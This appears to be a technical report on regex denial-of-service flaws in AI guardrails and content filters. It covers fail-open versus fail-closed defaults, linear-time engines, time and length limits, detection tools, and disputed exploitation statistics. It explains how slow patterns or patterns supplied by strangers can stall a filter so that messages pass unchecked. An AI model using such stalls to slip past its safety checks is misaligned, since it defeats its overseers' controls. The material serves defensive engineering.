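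Human review is the most careful option and the hardest to scale. If a guardrail that checks 10 messages a second goes down and a person needs 30 seconds per message, replacing it takes 300 reviewers. An attacker can also flood the queue, and tired reviewers may start approving everything. Review is realistic for a few important actions, especially if the user does it. A shopping agent could ask its user to confirm each payment, showing the actual amount and recipient rather than the agent's own summary. Asking about every timeout would be too much, since the blocked agent in Zhou and colleagues' test had 34 timeouts in ten tasks.

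### Which default for which service?

Failing closed suits services where one mistake can do serious harm or is hard to undo, such as bank transfers, access to medical records, or agents that can delete files. It also suits a homework helper for children, who can do without it for an hour. Penserai's *llm guardrails*, the documentation of a small open-source project, argues that operators who switch on a guardrail have asked for a check, so they will expect the system to block the action if the check didn't run.

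Failing open is easiest to justify when the filter mostly catches nuisances, when other protections remain, or when an outage would itself be dangerous. A game can run without its swear-word filter for ten minutes. A public website that posts flood warnings should probably stay up without its firewall if its own code is reasonably secure. Cloudflare chose to fail open in 2019, when it manually switched off its firewall worldwide to get its customers' sites back.

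Some services can fail closed by delaying messages rather than losing them. An email provider can hold messages until its spam filter recovers, and a forum can keep new posts hidden. A chat assistant can't hold a customer's question for long, but it can offer a phone number instead of an error message.

Failing closed is less effective for checks on a model's output if the application shows the reply while the model is still writing it. If Cygnal fails while set to fail closed, LiteLLM ends the reply with an error, but the user may already have read part of it. An operator who needs every reply checked has to hold each one back until its check finishes.

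The default can also differ between checks in the same service. The bank's chat assistant could fail open on the filter for rude language and fail closed on the filter that detects other customers' account numbers.

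## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Operators less often have to choose between failing open and failing closed if the guardrail nearly always returns a verdict. For a regex filter, the surest way to achieve this is to switch to a linear-time engine, which removes catastrophic backtracking from every pattern, including patterns nobody has checked. Time limits, length limits and tools that search for slow patterns are easier to add to an existing filter, but all of them leave gaps.

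### Changing the engine

RE2 is the best-known linear-time engine, and Google has used it in production since 2006. Google's *RE2, a regular expression library* states that safety is RE2's primary goal and that its designers meant it to handle patterns from untrusted users. RE2 follows all paths through a pattern at once, as Thompson's method does, and works within a memory budget that the operator can set. The standard engines of Rust and Go share no code with RE2 but also guarantee linear time. Microsoft's .NET has had a linear-time engine since 2022, but programmers have to switch it on.

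These engines don't support backreferences or lookaround. For most guardrails this is a small loss, because a few lines of ordinary code can do the same job. For example, if a pattern uses lookaround to avoid finding a 16-digit card number inside a longer number, the developer can have RE2 find every run of digits and then check the length of each run in Python. A filter that uses a backreference to find doubled words can instead find all the words and compare neighbours. But someone has to write this code and test that it still catches what the old pattern caught.

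Linear-time engines are often faster than backtracking ones in practice, though they can be slower on easy texts because they track every alternative even when the first one works. Turoňová, Holík and colleagues (2022), in *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, timed many engines on random 50-megabyte texts. RE2, which runs in linear time, took 0.14 seconds on average, while Python's standard engine, which backtracks, took 0.69. On short chat messages, the fixed overhead of each call probably matters more than matching speed.

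Python developers can easily install the wrong RE2 package. Google publishes the official one as google-re2 and warns that another, called re2, is unmaintained and not by RE2's authors. PyPI's *pyre2* describes a third package, which falls back to Python's standard engine when RE2 can't handle a pattern. The program keeps working, but patterns with lookaround can still backtrack catastrophically, and the developer may believe they are safe.

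The official package has small incompatibilities of its own. According to Fedora's *python3-google-re2*, developers must rewrite Python's `\Z`, which marks the end of a text, as `\z` and set options differently. JavaScript programmers can use *node-re2*, and Java programmers can use RE2J, a pure Java version of RE2.

### Remembering failures

Memoization keeps the backtracking engine but stops it from repeating work. When a path fails, the engine records its position in the pattern and in the text. Any other path that reaches the same pair of positions would also fail, so the engine abandons it. Smith and colleagues repaired Snort by applying the same idea to whole rules.

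The textbook pattern `(aa*)*` can split the letters a in "aaab" into groups in four ways, because each a after the first either starts a new group or extends the current one. The engine first takes all three letters as one group, fails at the b, and records that extending a group with the third letter fails. It then tries "aa" and "a", and records that starting a group with the third letter fails too. The remaining splits are "a" and "aa", which extends a group with the third letter, and three single letters, which starts a group with it. The engine has already recorded both failures, so it rejects these splits without checking the b again.

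With n letters there are 2n − 1 pairs to record, because the first letter can only start a group. Fifty letters produce 99 pairs instead of 563 trillion splits. At 100 million steps a second, a check that would have taken 65 days takes a few microseconds.

Memoization uses extra memory, because the engine may need a record for every pair of pattern position and message character. A pattern with 200 positions and a message of 10,000 characters make 2 million pairs, which take up 250 kilobytes at one bit each. For a 10-megabyte upload, the same pattern would need 250 megabytes. A selective form of memoization records only some of the pairs, but Ruby's developers chose to record all of them when they adopted the technique in 2022.

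Backreferences are a problem for memoization, as they are for Thompson's method, because paths that meet may have captured different text. Ruby turns memoization off for patterns with such features and offers a time limit instead. *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024) extends memoization to lookaround and atomic groups while keeping matching linear for both. Atomic groups are parts of a pattern that the engine doesn't re-enter once they have matched.

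The same paper gives a good reason to put the defence in the engine. It reports that two of ten patterns ChatGPT wrote to check email addresses could cause ReDoS. Newer models may do better, but developers who copy patterns they don't fully understand need an engine that tolerates bad ones.

### Nine languages compared

In a review posted in 2024, Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the standard regular expression engines of nine programming languages. The table follows the review's 2025 revision.

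| Language | Defence | On by default? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Linear-time engine | Yes | Safe |
| Go | Linear-time engine | Yes | Safe |
| Ruby | Memoization, time limit | Yes (memoization) | Partly safe |
| Java | Limited cache | Yes | Partly safe |
| PHP | Step limits | Yes | Partly safe |
| Perl | Cache, step limits | Yes | Partly safe |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit, second engine | No | Partly safe |
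| JavaScript (Node.js) | Second engine | No | Partly safe |
| Python | None | – | Not safe |

Python's rating matters most for AI guardrails, because Red Hat's detector and many similar tools use its standard engine. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that this engine had no defence against catastrophic backtracking and no built-in time limit, and they found no documented change since 2021. The work required is a weak reason to leave it this way, since Ruby's defences added about 1,100 lines of code, roughly 5% of the size of its engine.

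Node.js runs on Google's V8 engine, which gained a second, linear-time regex engine in 2020. In Node.js the new regex engine remained experimental, so the operator had to switch it on, and patterns with backreferences or lookaround still ran on the old one. The review also describes one pattern as slow in Node.js 15 and safe in version 20, but this seems true only with the new engine switched on. Java's maintainers added their cache in version 9 without documenting it as a defence.

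To measure the effect of the defences, the researchers took 1,000 patterns that detection tools had predicted to be slow, half exponential and half polynomial. They ran each pattern on old and new versions of the engines, with texts generated to slow it down. Far fewer patterns were slow on the newer versions. No exponential cases remained in JavaScript or C#, but the researchers had switched on the optional engines for this test, so an ordinary installation may do worse. Some exponential cases remained in Ruby and Java, and some polynomial ones in JavaScript and Java.

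The algorithm in Ruby 3.2 makes ReDoS attacks much harder, but a Ruby filter still needs a time limit. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026) write in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* that the algorithm makes these attacks impossible, which the result for Ruby contradicts.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also replaced the standard engines with RE2 in small web applications built on libraries with known ReDoS flaws. They sent each application 100 hostile requests a second for ten seconds, alongside normal traffic. With texts of 5,000 characters, the share of normal requests that timed out fell from 75% to zero for the code scanner Semgrep, and from 72% to 14% for the code formatter Black. The comparison is rough because the servers weren't all identical. The researchers don't explain Black's remaining timeouts, but slow code outside the regex engine could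 be one cause.

### What linear-time engines leave open

Counted repetition, such as "exactly 1,000 characters", can still slow linear-time engines. Engines like RE2 are fast because they save each set of states they reach and can look up the next set in one step when the same set and input character recur. Suppose a rule looks for a certain character followed by 1,000 others. The engine then has to track every place in the last 1,000 characters where that character appeared, and there are 2^1000 possible combinations of places. On some texts new combinations keep turning up, so the engine can rarely reuse a saved set.

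Turoňová and colleagues tested this on 8,099 real patterns whose maximum counts added up to more than 20. They wrote a program that generates a difficult text for each pattern and measured how long several engines took to search 50 megabytes of it.

| Engine | Average on random text | Patterns over 10 seconds | Patterns over 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 0.04 seconds | 1,181 | 216 |
| RE2 | 0.14 seconds | 1,116 | 110 |
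| Rust | 0.07 seconds | 295 | 96 |
| Hyperscan | 0.07 seconds | 3 | 0 |

Hyperscan, Intel's regex engine, looks almost immune here, but a version of the generator adapted to it slowed the intrusion detector Snort more than 100-fold for 32 rules, with 9,000-byte packets. The worst slowdown on a network card with its own regex hardware was 2,194-fold.

These results are serious for an intrusion detector, which has to keep up with a fast network, but much less worrying for a chat filter. An engine that takes 100 seconds to scan 50 megabytes takes about 20 milliseconds to scan a message of 10,000 characters. In the worst case that the linear-time guarantee allows, a pattern with a count of 1,000 takes about 10 million steps on such a message, or a tenth of a second. The delay becomes noticeable if the filter has dozens of these patterns or reads large uploads.

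Few patterns are at risk. The 8,099 patterns were under 2% of those that the researchers' tool could process, and among the other 435,000 they found only seven that took any linear-time engine over 100 seconds. Patterns for US social security numbers and 16-digit card numbers have small counts, which add up to nine and 16 respectively. An operator can replace a large count with an unlimited repetition, but the pattern then matches more texts and may cause false alarms. Prototype engines handle counts more efficiently, and research on them continues in *Efficient Regex Matching with Sparse Counting-Sets* (2026).

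Rust's regex engine runs a single search in linear time, but finding every match in a text can take quadratic time, according to its documentation, *Crate regex* on docs.rs. This is because each match starts a new search that may read to the end of the text. A filter that masks every card number should therefore have a stricter length limit than one that blocks a message at the first match.

### Limits on time, steps and length

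A time limit stops a slow match whatever the cause, including backreferences and large counts. But it stops the filter without deciding whether the text is safe, and an attacker can still use up the time allowed. Microsoft's Presidio allows 60 seconds by default, which is too long for a chat service. With a limit of a tenth of a second, an attacker needs 2,400 requests a minute to occupy four workers, and an ordinary cap on requests per user would probably stop that.

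The time limit should cover the whole check, because a filter that allows a tenth of a second for each of 50 patterns can take five seconds to check one message. If the limit is very short, an attacker who overloads the server can slow matching enough to make harmless messages time out as well.

To set a time limit in Python, the operator needs either a different regex library or a separate process that the main program can kill.

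A step limit restricts how many steps the engine takes rather than how long it runs, so the same text gives the same result however busy the server is. PHP, for instance, limits how often its engine may backtrack. Bhuiyan and colleagues find such limits too coarse, because a limit low enough to stop an attack on a simple pattern may also stop a legitimate match of a complicated pattern on a long text.

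Length limits work well against polynomial growth but do little against exponential growth. For example, a library called celo limited email addresses to between 6 and 60 characters, but a 25-character text still shut down the test server.

In another test, a length limit stopped some attacks by accident. Texts of 5,000 characters cut the throughput of an application built with the Python framework Django to about a tenth, but texts of 10,000 characters had no effect because the hosting company's servers rejected them as too long before they reached the application.

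A filter with a length limit has to refuse, truncate or split any text that exceeds it. Truncating is dangerous because an attacker can put the harmful part past the cutoff. Turoňová and colleagues make this objection to Snort's developers, who rely on length limits and timeouts to contain slow matching.

Splitting a text into pieces saves time, and the filter still checks all of it. At 100 million attempts a second, the pattern `a*a*` takes about 50 seconds on a text of 100,000 letters but half a second in total on a hundred pieces of 1,000 letters. The pieces have to overlap so that the filter doesn't miss a card number that crosses a boundary. Splitting works for short targets but not for patterns that connect distant parts of a text.

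Some researchers have trained models to recognise an attack from how much time, memory and processing power a request uses. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite one such system that wrongly flagged 1.3% of cases and missed 0.4%. At an error rate of 1.3%, a guardrail that checks a million harmless messages a day would raise 13,000 false alarms.

### Tools that find and repair slow patterns

Mahassadi and colleagues ran five detection tools on about 3,500 patterns. Most of the patterns came from RegexLib, a public collection that developers copy from. The rest came from programs with known ReDoS flaws, both before and after repair. Some of the tools analyse only the pattern itself, while others also run it on texts they generate.

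At least one of the five tools flagged 1,411 of the patterns. Of these, 1,051 (74%) were flagged by only one tool, and just five were flagged by all five tools.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The tool RAT looks only for exponential growth, so it passes quadratic patterns. ReDoSHunter looks for five kinds of problem, some of which no other tool covers. Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of the warnings from SafeRegex, another of the five, are false alarms. They also examined two patterns behind published vulnerabilities, and in each case two of the five tools missed the flaw. One pattern contained a backreference, a feature for which Liu and colleagues have since built a specialised detector.

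The study shows that a pass from one tool is weak evidence that a pattern is safe. It can't show which tool is best, because nobody knows how many of the 1,411 patterns are actually slow.

The researchers then combined the verdicts into a stricter test. They gave the 537 patterns that failed it to RegexScalpel, a program that rewrites slow patterns. It produced repairs for 401 of them, and 364 of those repairs passed the same test. Nearly all the repairs to RegexLib patterns passed, but 17 of 36 failed among patterns from programs that developers had already patched.

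The new pattern can pass and still match different texts from the original. RegexScalpel often adds anchors, which tie a pattern to the beginning or end of a text. Anchors at both ends can be harmless when a website checks that a form field contains only a date. But in a guardrail they could do serious harm, because a pattern for social security numbers would then match a message that consists only of the number and miss "My number is" followed by the same digits.

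RegexScalpel also commonly caps repetitions at 500. The repaired pattern then misses any match that needs more repetitions, the same kind of mistake that caused fastapi-guard's second vulnerability. A cap of 500 wouldn't help with `(aa*)*`, because a fifty-letter attack stays under it. If the operator later moves to a linear-time engine, the repaired pattern will contain a large repetition count, which such engines handle badly.

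A person who understands the pattern can often do better, for instance by replacing `(aa*)*` with `a*`. Before a filter goes into service, detectors can help find patterns to rewrite this way, as can automated tests that time each pattern on long texts it doesn't match.

### Patterns from strangers

According to the documentation of Rust's regex engine, "untrusted haystacks are easier to stomach than untrusted patterns", where a haystack is the text the engine searches. The safest policy is to refuse patterns from untrusted users and let them choose approved ones by name.

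If users only want to ban certain words or phrases, the filter can escape their text, as the marketplace should do with its sellers' shop names. Users may also ask for wildcards, such as an asterisk that stands for any text. Several wildcards in one phrase become overlapping loops, which make a backtracking engine take polynomial time. Limiting each phrase to one or two wildcards keeps the problem small.

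Services that must accept full patterns should use a linear-time engine and limit both the length of each pattern and its compiled size. Rust's engine limits compiled size by default, and its documentation advises starting with small limits and raising them when users need more.

A regex engine designed for safety can still crash. Google writes that RE2 avoids recursion so that it can't overflow the stack, but Bhuiyan and colleagues had to drop one library from their RE2 tests because of a stack overflow that they attribute to RE2's internals. Flaws like those in Ruby's engine can do more damage than a crash.

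Services that accept patterns from strangers should compile and match them in a separate process with a memory cap, a time limit that includes compilation, and no access to the network or secret keys. If a pattern crashes the process or exceeds a limit, only that process ends and the rest of the filter keeps running. The service can also compile each new pattern there before storing it and reject any that fail. This keeps crashing patterns out of the file that the main filter loads at startup.

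Isolation uses extra memory and adds some delay, because the service has to pass text between processes. Starting a new process for every message would be slow, so most services would keep a few running. Each customer with custom patterns should have its own process, though, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach other customers' texts.

### Priorities for a Python guardrail

For an operator whose guardrail uses Python's standard engine, a reasonable order is as follows.

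| Priority | Measure | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept only the names of approved patterns | Customers can't add their own | Slow patterns in the approved list |
| 2 | Move to google-re2, with no fallback | Rewriting patterns that use lookaround or backreferences | Large counts, very long texts |
| 3 | Limit the length of the text | Refusing or splitting long texts | Exponential patterns, if any remain |
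| 4 | Limit the time for the whole check | A separate process, and a policy for missing verdicts | Many slow requests in a row |
| 5 | Run several detectors and timing tests before release | Sorting out false alarms | Patterns that every tool misses |
| 6 | Repair patterns automatically | The filter may stop catching what it should | Repairs that are still slow |

The first measure takes very little code and would have prevented the flaw in Red Hat's detector. The new engine comes before the limits because it lets the filter finish its check, whereas a limit only cuts the check off. If the operator has to accept patterns from strangers, an isolated process replaces the first measure.

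Detectors rank low because most of the patterns they look for are harmless on RE2. An operator who must keep Python's standard engine should rank them second and the time limit third.

The operator can also split the patterns between two engines. If three of a filter's 60 patterns need lookaround, google-re2 can run the other 57, and the standard engine can run those three in a process that the filter kills after a tenth of a second. A hostile text can then leave at most three checks unfinished, and the operator can decide for each of them whether to block the message.

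## How serious is the threat in practice?

How much work is worth putting into rewriting patterns and isolating matches depends on how likely an attack is. Researchers disagree about this to an unusual degree. One group reports evidence that attackers exploited 97% of the ReDoS vulnerabilities published between 2019 and 2023, while another knows of no publicly described ReDoS attack.

### 490 vulnerabilities

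Mahassadi and colleagues found 490 ReDoS flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, the earliest from 2010. Only 341 entries had the official label for inefficient regexes in September 2025, so the researchers also searched the descriptions for phrases such as "catastrophic backtracking". The database gained fewer than 20 of these flaws a year before 2020, then 103 in 2020 and about 60 a year since.

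That makes ReDoS about one in 440 of the CVEs in the study, but it looks more common next to other individual types of flaw. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared it with the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main kinds of web vulnerability, in software from six programming language communities. From 2014 to 2023, ReDoS accounted for more CVEs than four of the ten, though far fewer than the top five.

Mahassadi and colleagues link the jump in 2020 to a rise in malicious activity during the pandemic, and read the later numbers as a sign that attackers remained interested. This is doubtful, because a CVE shows only that somebody reported a flaw, and better detection tools would have caused the same rise. MITRE's *2024 KEV Insights* points out that the reporter doesn't have to state whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

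The early counts may also be too low. Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues wrote in *Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (2017) that the same database already had over 150 acknowledged ReDoS flaws. Mahassadi and colleagues' figures imply only about 100 for all the years before 2020. Their search may have missed older entries that describe slow matching in different words. If so, part of the jump comes from a change in vocabulary.

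Scored ReDoS flaws have an average severity of 6.88, compared with 7.11 for other vulnerabilities. An attacker can exploit 98% of the ReDoS flaws over a network and 84% without logging in, which raises their scores. But a flaw that only stops a service rarely scores above 7.5, however easy it is to exploit, so the average mostly reflects the scoring formula.

### 277 out of 286

The 97% figure comes from checking the ReDoS collection against a list of about 5,000 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Some of the same researchers had compiled that list in an earlier paper, *Mining Five Years of Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Khoury, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2025). A flaw qualified if it appeared in CISA's KEV catalog or in data from Secureworks, GreyNoise or ClamAV. The ReDoS collection contained 286 flaws from the years the list covers, and 277 of them were on it.

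None of the 490 was in the KEV catalog, so all the evidence of exploitation must come from the other three sources. Mahassadi and colleagues don't explain what qualifies as exploitation in those sources. They write that ReDoS may be the category attackers are most likely to exploit "if these results bear out", a condition their abstract omits.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found signs of exploitation for 6.4% of all published CVEs between mid-2016 and the end of 2022. At that rate, about 18 of the 286 ReDoS flaws would have shown signs of exploitation.

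### Could the KEV catalog have missed them all?

CISA's KEV catalog is incomplete. Forescout's *Exposing the Exploited* (2024) combined four databases of exploited vulnerabilities and found that KEV contained 1,055 of the 2,087 flaws, about half. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a manual check of threat reports that found 14 exploited CVEs missing from the KEV lists the paper used.

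Random gaps can't explain the conflict, though. Suppose the catalog recorded only 5% of exploited flaws and missed the rest by chance. The probability of missing all 277 would be

0.95^277 ≈ 0.0000007

or less than one in a million. Either the catalog systematically leaves out ReDoS attacks, or most of the 277 never happened.

There may be a systematic gap, because companies may never find out what caused a stall. But that would make it hard to explain how three security companies identified nearly all of these flaws.

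The absence of ReDoS flaws from the catalog is also weak evidence that ReDoS is safe. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), the catalog held 1,766 entries on 3 November 2026, out of about 418,000 CVE records. If ReDoS flaws were as likely to be listed as any others, only about two of the 490 ReDoS flaws would appear, so finding none could easily be chance.

### What the list may have counted

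The three companies may have recorded more than attacks. GreyNoise's worldwide network of sensors picks up suspicious traffic, which can include scans by researchers. ClamAV is an antivirus program that recognises malicious files by their signatures, and somebody may have written a signature for a researcher's demonstration rather than for a real attack. ReDoS attacks also usually arrive in web requests, so antivirus software is an odd place to find them.

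Antivirus signatures are an established source of evidence that a vulnerability has been exploited, but the results depend heavily on the vendor. *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020) compared several vendors' signature descriptions and found that Symantec, the usual source for such studies, had missed at least 248 of 1,338 exploited vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2018.

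Counting working attack code as exploitation may also have inflated the figure. A demonstration that hangs the program is nearly a complete ReDoS attack, but is far from a usable attack for most other flaws, so a company that counts this way would include many ReDoS flaws. This can't be the full explanation, because only 47.4% of the ReDoS entries link to such code, although that is well above the 26.2% for other vulnerabilities.

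Other indicators in the same study don't fit a rate of 97%. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. Peak estimates for ReDoS flaws averaged 4.6%, compared with 7.3% for other flaws, a difference that could be due to chance. EPSS is trained partly on GreyNoise's data, so widespread ReDoS attacks on GreyNoise's sensors should have raised these estimates. None of the ReDoS entries links to Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, although about nine would if they were like entries for other flaws.

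Mahassadi and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that the forecasts have serious limits. I think a fault in the list is more likely than a near-universal wave of attacks that no victim has described.

They also found that ReDoS flaws reached their highest forecast sooner, after an average of 498 days instead of 698, and inferred that attackers develop code for them faster. But most of the ReDoS flaws date from 2020 or later, so they had less time to reach a peak.

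The list is public, so other researchers can check it. Until someone does, 97% shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often attackers exploit ReDoS.

### What research takes for granted

Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a ReDoS attack and think attackers still prefer to flood their targets with traffic. A flood works against almost any website, while ReDoS requires finding a slow pattern in a particular one. The GitLab flaw that CISA listed in October 2026 corrupts memory while the engine compiles a pattern, so its listing isn't evidence of a ReDoS attack.

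The reviewers also criticize their own field for rarely considering whether an application exposes the slow pattern to an attacker. Only 7 of the 35 papers they reviewed did so, while the others mostly studied patterns on their own or inside a library. A pattern that is very slow in laboratory tests may be harmless in practice if it reads only a configuration file written by the server's owner.

Thirty-two papers assumed that the attacker could send long requests repeatedly without running into a size limit, a rate limit or a firewall. In one study, a ten-second delay required texts of 100,000 to a million characters, far more than common web servers accept in a header.

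The papers used different definitions of slow. Some set the threshold at 100,000 processor instructions and one set it at 10 billion. At 100 million instructions a second, those take a millisecond and 100 seconds respectively. Only seven papers simulated a complete attack, and only one of those measured the effect on ordinary users.

Bhuiyan and colleagues propose a stricter definition. A slow pattern would count as a vulnerability only if someone demonstrated an attack on a realistically deployed web application, using little bandwidth, that made other users lose requests or wait extremely long. This would remove many weak reports, but it would be hard on library authors, who can't test every application that uses their code. A pattern that is harmless in one application may be exposed to attack in another.

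### "Malicious noise"

Many software maintainers think they already receive too many ReDoS reports. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected developers' comments about such reports from GitHub. In a comment about D3, a library for drawing charts, a developer called the reports "generally a huge waste of time" because D3 almost never handles input from users. In another, a developer pointed out that to trigger a reported flaw in npm, the JavaScript package manager, you would have to attack yourself.

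A third comment concerns a Python flaw that a malicious software package could trigger. Installing such a package can already run any code the attacker chooses, so the attacker would have little reason to just slow the installer down.

Some maintainers have formally disputed CVEs. Firewall developers did so in 2019 and 2020, and maintainers of the Python library py disputed CVE-2022-42969. A commenter in the library's discussion complained that a "low-quality finding" had received a CVE "without any significant cross-checking". The developer William Woodruff called ReDoS reports "malicious noise" that wears people out and makes them take real warnings less seriously.

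Developers' behaviour suggests that this view is common. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, automatically proposes updates that fix known flaws. Between June 2020 and January 2025 it proposed about a million updates for ReDoS flaws, and developers accepted 51.5% of them on average, a lower share than for other security updates. Some of the rejected proposals may have been unnecessary because the developer had already updated in another way.

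The complaint applies most strongly to scanners that examine only the pattern. Bhuiyan and colleagues partly blame academic researchers, whose detectors ended up in popular security tools without the checks a researcher would make by hand. The detectors also often give conflicting results, which adds to the problem.

### Why a short delay can still matter

The maintainers would be wrong to dismiss every delay of less than a second, because eight requests a second, each taking half a second, are enough to keep four workers busy.

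Bhuiyan and colleagues tested how much damage such requests can do to web applications on small cloud servers. With texts of 5,000 characters, the hostile traffic came to only about 4 megabits a second, which a home internet connection can supply. The table shows what happened to normal requests for five of the ten libraries when those libraries ran on the standard engines.

| Library | Severity score | Average response time | Requests that timed out |
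|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 7.5 | 139 ms | 75% |
| charset | 7.5 | 135 ms | 0 |
| Django (text shortening) | 5.9 | 2,616 ms | 0 |
| semver | 5.3 | 1,798 ms | 0 |
| lodash | 5.3 | 127 ms | 0 |

Servers unaffected by the attack responded in roughly 110 to 140 milliseconds. Semgrep's average response time looks normal only because it excludes requests that never got an answer.

The severity scores were a poor guide to practical impact. The flaw in charset had one of the highest scores but barely affected the average user, while the flaw in semver had one of the lowest and cut the server's throughput by more than 90%. Scores for the same flaw can also differ between databases. GitHub gives a flaw in node-email-check 7.5, and the security company Snyk gives it 5.3.

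The damage can also outlast the attack. When the researchers attacked Semgrep with texts of 25 characters, the server recovered as soon as they stopped. With 1,000 characters, the server did not recover within the one-minute test, even though the attack lasted only ten seconds.

These servers had one processor each and no spare copies or intrusion detection, so a large company's website would probably hold up better. The tests show that some reported flaws are dangerous to a small service and others are nearly harmless, roughly as both sides of the argument would expect.

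### Forty-one flaws in Java applications

An older study measured how many slow patterns an attacker can reach. Wüstholz and colleagues extracted 2,864 regexes from 150 popular Java web applications on GitHub. Their tool, Rexploiter, classified 37 as exponential and 522 as slower than linear but not exponential, about 20% in total.

Rexploiter then checked the code around each slow pattern to determine whether text from a user could reach the pattern, whether the program's other checks would let a hostile text through, and whether that text could be long enough to cause a serious delay. For example, if a website rejects email addresses over 254 characters before applying a pattern that becomes slow only on longer texts, the tool doesn't raise a warning.

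These checks reduced 559 slow patterns to 46 warnings. The researchers examined each warning by hand and confirmed 41 exploitable flaws in 27 applications. For each flaw, they built a complete attack that made the server hang for more than ten minutes. Only five of the flaws involved exponential patterns.

The study supports the maintainers on one point, since most slow patterns didn't lead to a warning. But nearly a fifth of the applications had at least one flaw that a stranger could use to stop the server. The researchers doubted that length limits would solve the problem. Amazon, for instance, allowed product reviews of about 25,000 characters, long enough for a quadratic pattern to cause trouble.

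A year later, Staicu and Pradel tested 2,846 popular live websites and judged 339 of them, or 12%, to be vulnerable. Bhuiyan and colleagues caution that this method of identifying vulnerable sites from outside can flag safe sites and miss vulnerable ones.

The 12% and one-fifth figures are too old to use as estimates for 2026, because Java has since added its cache, other engines have gained defences, and the applications have changed.

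### Are filters a special case?

The maintainers' best objections mostly don't apply to safety filters. Filters are built to check strangers' text, which a charting library rarely handles. An attack on a shared filter can also affect other users, because the filter checks everyone's messages.

Filters also tend to have a lot of patterns, and an attacker needs only one that is slow. If a share q of patterns is slow, the chance that a filter with N patterns has at least one is

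1 − (1 − q)^N

A 2018 study of over 400,000 patterns from Python software, cited by Mahassadi and colleagues, found that 1% were vulnerable. At that rate, a filter with 60 patterns has a 45% chance of containing at least one vulnerable pattern, and a filter with 200 has an 87% chance. This calculation treats the patterns as independent, which is unrealistic if one author wrote them all or copied the same fragment into several. Some vulnerable patterns would also slow the filter too little to matter.

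A stalled filter also holds up every request, not just those for one page. Some filters fail open, meaning they let requests through unchecked when they fail, so people who don't want to take a website down may still have a reason to attack its filter.

People who write firewall rules have known about slow patterns for years, and some filters run on linear-time engines or stop a match after a set number of steps. But a library used by an ordinary website may have no such protection. Someone who only wants to stop a chatbot can also ignore the filter's patterns and flood the language model with long prompts, which take a lot of computation to answer.

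I think filters deserve more concern than the average program with a ReDoS report. I base this on their exposure and attackers' motives, though publicly described attacks are lacking for filters too. An operator whose guardrail runs on a backtracking engine has good reason to change the engine, but not to treat the problem as an emergency unless strangers can supply the patterns.

### Will AI audits bring better reports?

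AI tools could reduce the noise in vulnerability reports by tracing how untrusted input reaches the regex engine, which pattern scanners don't do. An audit with Claude Mythos Preview produced the kind of report maintainers ask for. The report, on Red Hat's guardrail, identified the request field through which a stranger's pattern reached the engine.

*Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that tries to produce such evidence automatically. For each class of vulnerability, the system generates a detector and runs it on a program's source code. It then tries to build two proofs for every suspicious spot, one that the flaw exists and one that an attacker can exploit it. For ReDoS, the second proof would have to establish exploitability, which most of the 35 papers did not address.

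The system's developers tested it on flaws from the KEV catalog. The catalog is a sensible source of flaws that matter, but a poor basis for testing ReDoS, since Mahassadi and colleagues found no ReDoS flaws in it.

AI could just as easily increase the number of unhelpful reports. Someone can ask a model to search thousands of libraries for ambiguous patterns and submit every result without checking whether untrusted input ever reaches the pattern. A volunteer may need an afternoon to assess a report that took almost no effort to send.

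The ReDoS counts can't yet show whether AI auditing is turning up more real flaws or more noise. Mahassadi and colleagues collected their counts around September 2025, before the 2026 audits. The longer list at GCVE includes GitHub's advisories as well as CVEs, so its length doesn't indicate a surge. A useful comparison would track how many reports maintainers accept, reject or dispute, not just the total, before and after AI auditing became common.
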